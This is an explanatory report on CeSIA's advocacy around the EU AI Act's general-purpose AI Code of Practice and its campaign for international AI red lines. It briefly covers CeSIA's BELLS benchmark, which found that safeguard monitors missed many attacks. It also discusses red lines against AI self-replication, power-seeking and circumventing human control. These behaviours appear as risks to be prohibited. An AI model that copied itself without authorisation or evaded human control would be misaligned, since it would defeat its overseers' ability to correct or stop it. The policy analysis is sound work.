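# CeSIA's advocacy on the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI rules

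## CeSIA and the European rules for general-purpose AI

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, is a Paris non-profit that tries to shape how governments regulate the most capable AI models. Its European work centres on the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with these rules. CeSIA helped draft the Code in 2024 and 2025 and campaigned for "red lines", or prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are unacceptable under any circumstances. It has since worked on how companies and regulators apply the Code.

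### The duties of model providers

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The legal definition, which governs *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, requires "significant generality" and excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Generality is hard to measure, so regulators also look at training compute, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train the model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 10^23 FLOP as the point where the rules begin to apply.

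Above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and places it in a stricter class, GPAI models with systemic risk. According to CSET, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already in that class. A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate models itself. Under the definition that goes with the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, "systemic risk" covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where the harm stems from high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale.

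Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider, whatever the size of the model. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models, and must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The article exempts open-source models from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, so a company that gives away the weights of a very large model must still meet them.

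The EU AI Act's *Article 55* (2024) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model against digital and physical intrusion. Separately, they must notify the European Commission that they have such a model, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

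Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers' tests to reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. The EU's legislators left this open on purpose. The duties are high-level and providers may meet them by different technical means (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), so Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice. A code is also easier to revise than a regulation, which helps because testing methods date quickly. If this arrangement fails, Article 56 lets the Commission set common rules itself.

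This choice gave groups like CeSIA a chance to influence the rules. The AI Act became law before anyone had settled what adequate risk management meant, so that had to be decided while the Code was being drafted. However, civil society organisations had no guaranteed role in the drafting. Under Recital 116 of the Act, the AI Office "could, where appropriate" consult them.

### The Code and its timetable

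The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency** serves Article 53 and consists mainly of a standard form on which a provider records the model's design, training data, energy use and intended uses. Providers keep the form for ten years.
- **Copyright**, also under Article 53, covers matters such as respecting websites' machine-readable refusals when collecting training data, and handling complaints from rights holders.
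- **Safety and Security** serves Article 55. It is by far the longest chapter, it concerns only models with systemic risk, and it is the one that CeSIA cares about.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, which according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. CSET calls the signatories' benefit a "presumption of conformity", which slightly overstates it. Under Article 53, that phrase applies only to formal European standards, and providers can rely on a code only until such a standard exists.

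The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

Any model released since 2 August 2025 has had to comply with the duties from the start, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office could not punish providers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, or have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

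The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delayed other parts of the AI Act by more than a year but left these dates unchanged. The change in August was also gentler than the list of powers suggests. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It still sent its first formal requests for information within three weeks, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

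### One model's passage through the Safety and Security chapter

Suppose that a company trains a model, M, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has signed the Code. (The company, the model and the test results below are invented; the steps are the Code's.)

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it judges and manages risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it must confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about M, and no later than two weeks before launch. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy. The framework contains the company's systemic risk acceptance criteria, the limits it will use to decide whether M's risks are acceptable. These are measurable tiers, at least one of which the company's models have not reached. For cyberattacks, the company writes that a model enters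 the forbidden tier if it can break into five of ten well-defended test networks without human help.

**Identify.** The company must always examine four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyber offence
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model
- harmful manipulation of people

The company must also look for other systemic risks particular to M, considering its capabilities, its tendencies and the conditions of its use, such as how closely humans oversee it. For each risk, the company writes scenarios. In one, a criminal group with modest skills uses M to shut down a hospital's computers.

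**Analyse.** The company gathers outside evidence from research and past incidents, then tests M with benchmarks, expert attackers and studies of how much M helps a human do something dangerous. It traces how each scenario could unfold (the Code calls this risk modelling) and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number, a score or a verbal judgement. In the cyber tests, M breaks into four of the ten networks.

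**Compare.** Four networks is below the limit of five, but the Code also requires a safety margin, because testers may have failed to draw out M's full ability, users may find ways around its safeguards, and new abilities may emerge after the tests. Our company has set its margin at two networks, which lowers the effective limit to three, so M's risk is unacceptable.

**Proceed or stop.** The company cannot release M as it stands. It trains M to refuse certain requests, adds filters and limits early access to customers it has vetted. It then repeats the whole sequence, and this time the testers, working against the new safeguards, get M into only one network. If the other risks also fall within their limits, the company can release M after sending the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision. Monitoring continues after release, and if M contributes to a serious disruption of critical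 infrastructure, the company has two days to report it.

The weakness is that the company chose both the figure of five and the margin. It has to justify them to the AI Office, but the Code contains no figure of its own, and a company willing to take more risk could have chosen eight. CSET still sees value in the procedure, because a company that has committed itself in advance cannot quietly loosen its limits when a launch date approaches. This improves on earlier practice, since CSET notes that companies had almost never defined acceptable risk before. But the procedure does more to keep a company consistent than to limit how much risk it accepts. Outsiders will also struggle to check the result, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only in limited circumstances. CeSIA's red-lines proposal addresses companies' freedom to set their own limits, which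 comes from Measure 4.1 of the Code, and its later work on risk modelling addresses the quality of the underlying analysis.

### The organisation

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a French association that promotes research on reducing catastrophic risks. CeSIA dates its creation to March 2024, although its funding appeal on the platform Manifund lists May. The founders had spent two years teaching AI safety at EffiSciences and had created ML4Good, a ten-day training camp that organisers in several countries have since copied. The appeal included a first-year budget of about $338,000, of which the founders had already raised $150,000. By the winter of 2024–2025, CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers.

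CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, teaches AI safety at the École Normale Supérieure. His OECD profile, *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*, also lists his work on the Code of Practice. Florent Berthet, who had run EffiSciences, became head of operations, and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, became scientific director. The larger funders CeSIA lists are philanthropic: Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Effektiv Spenden and an anonymous Swedish foundation. The EU's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the training camps. CeSIA lists no AI company among its larger funders, but it has personal ties to the industry. Its first board included Milo Rignell of the French AI company LightOn, and one of its advisers, Fabien Roger, worked at Anthropic.

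CeSIA was a small group with many activities, and Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked on the Manifund page whether it was spreading itself too thin. Berthet conceded that it might have to narrow its focus, but argued that the activities support one another. He said teaching brings in recruits and volunteers, while technical work brings contact with public bodies that want tools and expertise, which leads to opportunities to advise on policy. CeSIA's main technical project at the time was BELLS, a benchmark that tests the monitoring systems around a language model instead of the model itself. Every safeguard CeSIA tested had a detection rate below 34.2 percent on at least one set of attacks. Such results give officials who need to know whether companies' safeguards work a reason to meet with CeSIA.

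Some evidence suggests that the approach gave CeSIA access to official institutions. CeSIA reports close links with LNE, the national metrology laboratory that was to help run France's AI evaluation body, and a partnership with the OECD on how to set quantitative risk thresholds. The OECD also added BELLS to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Most of this evidence comes from CeSIA itself, and it shows access more than influence. It also does not show how much of that access came from the technical work rather than from persistence or from being almost the only such group in France.

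Advocacy has since become central to CeSIA's work. In mid-2024 Berthet wrote that CeSIA had "yet to engage on advocacy per se". In a 2026 recruitment notice, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, CeSIA said its goal for the next 18 months was to build the capacity "to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones". The title compares the AI industry to banking before the financial crisis, when banks calculated their own capital requirements using models they had designed. A company that writes its own acceptance criteria under the Code is in a similar position, although the AI Office now has powers that were missing from the voluntary supervision of banks that CeSIA describes.

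### Why France matters

France has influence over EU technology policy, and its government expressed serious reservations about the AI Act during the negotiations. Mistral AI lobbied to remove the rules on general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former digital minister who had invested in Mistral, worked to loosen them, according to Lucie Philippon's *Introduction to French AI Policy* (2024). He also sat on the committee that advised the government on generative AI, alongside Mistral's founder, Arthur Mensch, and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun. In March 2024 the committee published a report that dismissed most concerns about catastrophic risk as overblown and strongly supported open-source models.

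CeSIA considers the support for open source a safety problem in its own right. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model and the developer cannot take it back, so CeSIA worries about misuse by many scattered users and about losing the means of control. The AI Act partly addresses this concern by denying the open-source exemption to models with systemic risk. The burden of the remaining duties on open developers depends on the Code, and therefore on who helps write it.

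Philippon had worked with the French government on AI governance since January 2024, and CeSIA lists her among its collaborators. She estimated that France's AI safety community numbered about 20 people, with CeSIA as the only organisation focused on reducing AI risk. She thought the government was sceptical mainly because "barely anybody has tried presenting the AI Safety side of the debate". If she is right, a few well-informed people could make a large difference. But her own account of Mistral and Cédric O suggests that France had a national champion to protect and would have resisted strict rules however well anyone argued for them. In their Manifund appeal, CeSIA's founders also named "bad economic incentives" among AI companies and policymakers as one likely cause of failure.

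## CeSIA's part in drafting the Code of Practice, 2024–2025

Work on the Code began in the autumn of 2024, when CeSIA was about six months old. CeSIA was one of hundreds of participants, and its director now says that some of its recommendations went into the text word for word. The claim is hard to check because there are few public records of who asked for what during the drafting.

### How the Code was written

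Independent experts wrote the Code under the AI Office's oversight. They chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on what became the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald, an Austrian professor who studies AI evaluation, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. According to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including AI companies, academics, member states and civil society groups.

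Participants could give input at several points. The AI Office held a consultation in September 2024, before any draft existed. Respondents filled in a questionnaire and could upload one document of their own, and the chairs were to base the first draft on the answers. The chairs had received nearly 430 submissions when they published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that November. Participants could then comment on each draft through an online form and take part in the working groups. AI companies also had their own workshops. *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that these companies received a further revision in June 2025, after the last public draft.

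Comments on the November draft were due by 28 November 2024, and the chairs published the next draft three weeks later, on 19 December. In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they called it a work in progress and said they had mainly clarified the text and added essential details. They took comments until 15 January 2025, published a third draft on 11 March and missed their early May target for the final version, which appeared on 10 July. With so little time, the chairs could use a comment that proposed exact wording more easily than a general complaint, so some participants' sentences may plausibly have gone into the Code unchanged.

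The chairs thanked participants collectively and did not record who had suggested which provision, so outsiders can rarely tell whose suggestions were adopted. The consultation form warned respondents that their contributions "may be made publicly available", but participants themselves posted much of what is now public. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights group, published its consultation response, and ACT (2024), an industry association, published its answers on the November draft.

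### What CeSIA says it contributed

During the drafting, CeSIA described itself as "one of the organizations involved" and said it wanted "robust safety considerations for frontier AI systems" in the Code. It did not name any provision it was seeking. Its later statements are more confident but hardly more specific. In a funding appeal from late 2025, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* (2025), CeSIA wrote that its recommendations "have been integrated" into the Code. In a recruitment notice, *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026), it described its contributions as "incorporated".

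The strongest claim about CeSIA's part is in the CV of its director, Segerie, who calls himself a contributor to "all three rounds" of the Code and says that recommendations were "included verbatim in the final draft". He does not identify the recommendations or the passages. "Final draft" could mean the Code of July 2025 or the draft of March 2025, which some participants also called final.

The claim that the Code includes CeSIA's wording verbatim rests on the word of CeSIA and its director. A search for CeSIA's submissions found none, although it may have published them on its own website. The claim should be easy to prove with a dated submission containing a sentence that was missing from the draft under discussion and present in the next one. Such a match would show that CeSIA had asked for the wording before the chairs adopted it, but would not settle who deserved the credit, since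 another participant might have proposed the same sentence. CeSIA's participation is less doubtful, since Segerie's OECD profile also mentions it.

The claim could still be true despite the lack of evidence. CeSIA gives precise evidence of its influence where it can. For example, it counts 11 citations of its contribution in the report on the expert consultation for the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. The Code has no such citations, so a participant whose sentence the chairs had copied could point only to its own submission as evidence. CeSIA could settle the matter by publishing its submission next to the matching passage.

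CeSIA also had a connection to Bengio, one of the chairs. He supported an op-ed in which CeSIA called for red lines, and he gave a keynote at a symposium it co-organised in Paris. Segerie's CV lists two 2025 publications with him. CeSIA may therefore have been able to make its case outside the formal process, without leaving a record. The connection also makes CeSIA's influence harder to establish. Bengio was already prominent in warning about the dangers of losing control of AI, so a safeguard that both he and CeSIA wanted could have entered the Code without CeSIA's help.

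The November draft already listed loss of control as a systemic risk, required companies to define an intolerable level of risk and provided for independent testing, so these ideas cannot have come from CeSIA's comments on the drafts. CeSIA could have proposed them in the September consultation, but it would have been one of more than 400 participants. Its comments are more likely to have affected how the chairs developed these provisions over the next eight months.

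### Limits on acceptable risk

The November draft would have required each company to sort its models' dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, including at least one tier where the risk was "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The company would have had to use safeguards to keep risk below that level and explain how it would reduce risk further.

The chairs had not yet decided who would define the tiers. They asked participants what the tiers should be and whether a standard or consensus was already forming, so limits common to all companies were still possible. They also planned to add key performance indicators (KPIs), which would show whether a company had met a commitment. However, the November draft contained a generous exception. A company that had reached its own conditions for stopping could continue if it presented a cost-benefit analysis.

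In March the chairs dropped the indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that "Stakeholders should not expect the final adopted version of the Code to contain KPIs". LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the change as a move from prescriptive rules to expectations about results, which gave companies more freedom in how they met the Code's safety aims. The indicators might never have included a maximum level of risk, but dropping them removed an obvious place in the Code for figures that would apply to every company.

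The final Code is stricter about procedure than the November draft because it includes measurable criteria and a safety margin. But the chairs did not adopt common limits, so each company still sets its own under Measure 4.1.

CeSIA considered this victory incomplete. In its late 2025 appeal, it named the measure as a target for further work on common thresholds. In its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures*, it complained that developers assess themselves against thresholds "they set for themselves". If CeSIA asked the chairs for common limits during the drafting, it did not get them.

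### Independent evaluation

A company that tests its own model has an interest in a good result. The November draft therefore committed companies to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or outside evaluators. It also committed them to enable independent testing after release, which could include giving researchers access to the model and assuring them that the company would not retaliate against legitimate research.

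The word "sufficient" gave companies wide discretion. The chairs also asked when outside testing before release might be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and how the Code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. A strict requirement would achieve little if too few evaluators were qualified to do the testing.

The March draft narrowed the requirement and gave companies a grace period until November 2025, according to LexisNexis. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, a critique for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters found the role of external evaluations still unclear. He also warned that American technology companies were influencing the Code and that it might merely legitimise what they already did. In June, according to Bertuzzi, the chairs kept outside evaluators but set conditions under which companies could use internal teams.

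The final Code requires outside evaluators, a clearer duty than in November, but it allows two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

CeSIA wrote in its July 2026 newsletter that AI models face "no mandatory independent evaluation whatsoever". This is accurate for the AI Act, which requires providers to test their models but not to use outside evaluators, but it is too sweeping for companies that have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Other groups had also pressed for outside scrutiny. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the four working groups, asked for independent oversight in its comments on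 the November draft. Even if the chairs strengthened this part of the Code in response to civil society, CeSIA would share the credit with other groups.

### The list of systemic risks

The November draft committed companies to treat six things as systemic risks:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- automated use of models for AI research and development, which could make progress much faster and less predictable
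- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By March, the compulsory list no longer included automated AI research or discrimination. The other four items remained, with manipulation narrowed to harmful manipulation, and the final Code included all four.

The result was mixed for CeSIA, which was worried mainly about catastrophic risks. Loss of control stayed on the list of systemic risks, but the chairs removed automated AI research, which CeSIA later used as an example of how widely companies' safety limits differ. CAIDP wanted a broader list and, after the November draft, asked the chairs to recognise "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk, but the March draft narrowed the list.

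### The dispute over the March draft

The shorter list caused the most visible conflict of the drafting process. In a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, civil society groups objected to the "downgrading" of three risks: violations of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The March draft had moved them to an appendix of risks that companies could choose to consider, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories argued that the Code now risked falling short of the AI Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports them, since it includes harm to fundamental rights.

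Compared with the November draft, the clearest loss is discrimination, which had been on the compulsory list. The chairs had not yet listed AI-generated child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and had only asked participants how the list should deal with them.

The chairs accepted that the optional risks were serious, but moved them because they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. This makes sense when the harm arises from a particular use of AI. If recruitment software rejects women, for example, the AI Act already has rules for the companies that sell and use it, and those companies know more about the setting than the maker of the underlying model.

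The argument is weaker when the fault lies in the model itself and passes into thousands of products. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing laws did not cover such cases. It cited research finding that larger language models understood an American dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. If prejudice can grow with a model's size, it resembles the other risks in the Safety and Security chapter, and a company that builds a recruitment tool on the model is poorly placed to correct it.

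CeSIA is not listed as a signatory of the letter. Its absence is not evidence that it supported the shorter list, because organisations do not sign joint letters for many reasons, including lack of time or not being asked.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from the company that hosts many of the world's open models, welcomed some of the changes but objected that the chairs had kept two of the "most problematic" risk categories while weakening transparency. It also raised concerns about the effect on smaller organisations. Only a few large providers have to follow the Safety and Security chapter, so its direct burden on small firms is limited. The transparency objection is stronger, because small firms often build on large companies' models and need to know how they work. CAIDP also attacked the March draft for requiring too little disclosure.

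In early July 2025, days before the Code appeared, the heads of leading European companies called for a two-year pause in applying both the Code and the AI Act. They cited the Act's complexity and its effect on competitiveness, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The chairs were therefore under pressure to shorten the Code while civil society groups were asking them to restore what they had cut.

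The drafters made some concessions on rights. Bertuzzi reported that the June revision had broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. Under the final Code, a company must consider risks to fundamental rights when it looks for systemic risks beyond the compulsory four, but it only has to analyse those it identifies as systemic. It can therefore leave discrimination out of the full assessment if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. It must always assess loss of control, because that is one of the compulsory four.

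## The proposal for AI red lines and its link to the Code

Under the Code, each company sets its own limits on risk, even for loss of control, whereas CeSIA wanted limits that companies could not set for themselves. In 2024 CeSIA published an op-ed, supported by Bengio, whose French title translates as "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". On 14 October that year, its scientific director, Vincent Corruble, held a symposium at Sorbonne University. SCAI's *Paris AI Safety Symposium* (2024), the university's announcement, listed a panel with people from AI companies and from the British and French safety institutes. CeSIA reported that the panel showed "unanimous interest" in red lines. This interest did not commit the panellists to anything, and CeSIA took almost another year to turn the idea into a public demand.

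### The Global Call

CeSIA launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025 with The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call that morning at the United Nations in New York. The Call urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

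The launch statement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and 9 former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's website now lists more than 300 individuals, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, and more than 90 organisations. CeSIA's funding appeal mentions "10 former heads of state", but some of them were only ministers. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, but their employers are not on the list of organisations, although the Chinese AI company Z.ai is.

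The signatories did not endorse any particular red line. The website gives examples, but the campaign leaves the choice to future "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". This made the Call easy to sign, because someone who wanted to ban autonomous weapons did not have to agree with someone who wanted to ban self-improving AI. It also left governments fifteen months for the harder task of choosing the red lines. CeSIA has since worked on the red lines in a model treaty that the Future of Life Institute published in 2026. These red lines include bans on autonomous cyberweapons and on circumventing human control.

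Some people in AI safety were disappointed that the Call does not mention extinction. CeSIA left the word out because it expected most of the heads of state and organisations to refuse to sign otherwise. The Call warns instead about losing "meaningful human control", which would come before extinction in most scenarios that worry CeSIA. The choice is reasonable, because a ban that prevented the loss of control would also prevent what follows from it. But leaving out extinction makes loss of control look like less of a priority. The Call lists it alongside disinformation and mass unemployment, so a government could act on those alone and say that it had responded.

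The campaign cites arms control as evidence that rival states can agree on prohibitions, but some of its examples are stronger than others. The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention set up an inspectorate that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. The campaign wants inspections for AI too, possibly by a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

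### Banned uses and banned behaviours

A red line can apply to a use of AI or to a behaviour of an AI system. Segerie and Russell explain the difference in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. A ban on a use restricts people. If mass surveillance of public spaces is banned, nobody may deploy a system for it, even if the system is capable of it. A ban on a behaviour restricts the system itself, and its developer has to make sure it complies. For example, a system would have to refuse detailed help with a biological weapon, however cleverly a user phrased the request.

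The campaign does not always use "behaviour" in this sense. On its website, it explains the word as "what the AI systems can do", and one of its examples would ban systems "capable of replicating" without human authorisation. A model that could copy itself but never did would break that rule but comply with a ban on the act of copying. The difference matters for the Code because companies' limits mostly concern what a model can do.

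Self-replication is much easier to define than power-seeking because it leaves a visible result, an unauthorised copy of the system running somewhere. A system that requests more computing power may be gathering resources for itself or trying to finish the task its user set. The OECD post suggests defining power-seeking as an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That definition would also cover a system that installs useful software, so regulators would need a list of exceptions.

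A clearly defined risk can still be hard to test for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI listed autonomous replication among the risks it understood poorly or could not yet evaluate well. Testers can recognise a copy when a model makes one, but a model that fails to copy itself in the laboratory might still succeed elsewhere, with better tools or more time.

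The most serious practical objection is that developers may be unable to meet this requirement. The OECD post would require them to show, before release, that their systems will not cross a red line. Its own answer to whether developers of current language models could do this is "probably they cannot". Developers cannot fully explain why a model produces a given output, and users keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards.

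Segerie and Russell reply by comparing AI to nuclear power, where a regulator sets the acceptable probability of an accident according to what the public needs, and an operator who cannot meet it may not run the plant. This position is coherent, but applied strictly it would keep many existing models off the market, which the Call does not spell out. The Code requires less, since a company can release a model without proving that the harm will never happen.

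### Article 5 and Measure 4.1

The OECD post also treats the AI Act and the Code as a single set of red lines that bans uses such as social scoring. These bans come from Article 5 of the Act, whose other prohibitions include subliminal manipulation and some real-time biometric identification. They are law, so companies cannot adjust them to their own risk tolerance.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, each provider sets its own limits, so the measure itself does not ban anything. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has written a template for companies called *Safety and Security Framework*, which shows how much freedom this leaves. The template's unacceptable tier for cyberattacks covers models that can carry out attacks of a specified sophistication on their own, but METR says companies can customise this wording because the Code does not prescribe it.

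Merging the two provisions makes European law look stricter than it is, because the EU has red lines for some uses of AI but none for the most dangerous capabilities of the largest models.

The large developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. CeSIA wanted to turn these separate limits into shared ones. In its late 2025 appeal, it proposed to bring the companies' safety teams together, agree on common definitions, and then persuade the AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute to include them in official guidance. Ideally, the participants would first agree how much risk was acceptable and derive the capability thresholds from that. If the companies refused, CeSIA would press regulators to set the thresholds without them.

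CeSIA thinks common rules would benefit cautious companies by stopping less cautious competitors from gaining an advantage. That is plausible, but a minimum that all the companies already accept can be no stricter than the loosest of their current limits. To get a stricter minimum, CeSIA would have to persuade at least one company to tighten its policy, or a regulator to require it.

Shared limits would also spread any mistake to every company. CeSIA itself cites OpenAI's nervousness in 2019 about releasing GPT-2, a language model that now looks harmless. Caution was reasonable on the evidence of the time, but CeSIA accepts that a ban on models at the level of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been an error. It therefore wants to confine red lines to severe international risks and let regulators update the technical definitions. But CeSIA also wants the lines drawn before the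 point of no return, which it thinks people could pass without noticing, and lines drawn that early will sometimes ban something harmless.

### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's

CeSIA's main example of diverging limits concerns AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is met if an AI agent does research at a superhuman level, or if developing a new generation of model takes one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. At that pace, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

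In the version CeSIA cited, Anthropic's limit was two years of progress in one year. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. Two years of progress in one would therefore be growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

CeSIA shortens this to "5x" against "2x", which makes OpenAI's limit look two and a half times as loose, but the figures are not directly comparable. Suppose both companies measured progress in the same way and started from the same normal speed. Three months at five times that speed would produce 15 months of progress, and nine months at normal speed would add nine more. The total of 24 months of progress in a year would exactly reach Anthropic's limit, and would also reach OpenAI's if three months counts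 as "several". However, a steady fourfold acceleration would far exceed Anthropic's limit without ever reaching OpenAI's.

The baselines also differ. OpenAI starts from the pace of progress in 2024, while Anthropic starts from the average over roughly the preceding six years. If progress in 2024 was faster than that average, OpenAI's limit is looser than the figure of five suggests. There is also no accepted rate for converting a generation of models into effective compute. The companies would have to agree on what they were measuring before CeSIA could harmonise the two numbers.

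*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly objects that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". It estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the measured trigger fired. That would take roughly seven months at fivefold speed, so the estimate depends on how long "several months" is. It also criticizes OpenAI for using outside evaluators for the other risks tracked in its GPT-5.5 report but not for self-improvement. It proposes instead a halt once models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body.

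OpenAI's threshold still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework, which contains the threshold, remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the Code and Californian law. That document has risk tiers for the Code's four compulsory risks but no separate tier for AI self-improvement. The chairs had dropped automated AI research from the compulsory list, so CeSIA's favourite example falls outside the part of Measure 4.1 that every signatory must apply.

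Anthropic's policy has changed more. In February 2026 it abandoned its promise never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures, as CeSIA noted in its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. The policy still has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether Anthropic has observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current ones.

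A forecast would not have set off OpenAI's measured trigger, which requires months of actual acceleration. The companies also attach different consequences to their limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, and for self-improvement it requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. A common numerical threshold would achieve little if one company stopped on reaching it and another carried on.

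Cybersecurity, like self-improvement, supports the case for outside judgement. OpenAI has announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, one level lower. It deserves credit for saying so publicly, but it both wrote the threshold and decided whether the evidence met it.

### The harmonisation workshops

CeSIA began with a pilot workshop for ten leaders of organisations and staff from AI companies. It says the participants agreed on the need to harmonise thresholds. The funding appeal twice dates this workshop to October 2024, but the Global Call's website places a gathering in New York in October 2025, shortly after the launch. If these were the same event, 2025 is more likely. CeSIA published a detailed account of its activities in the winter of 2024–2025, and that account does not mention any such workshop.

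By the spring of 2026 the campaign had held six workshops in five countries, including Singapore, India and the UK. It reports that the same six subjects "surfaced independently" each time:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

"Independently" is an overstatement because the same campaign convened the meetings. Four of the subjects also closely match the Code's compulsory risks, which experts in the field already knew. The participants agreed on what to worry about, which is easier than agreeing on how much risk to accept.

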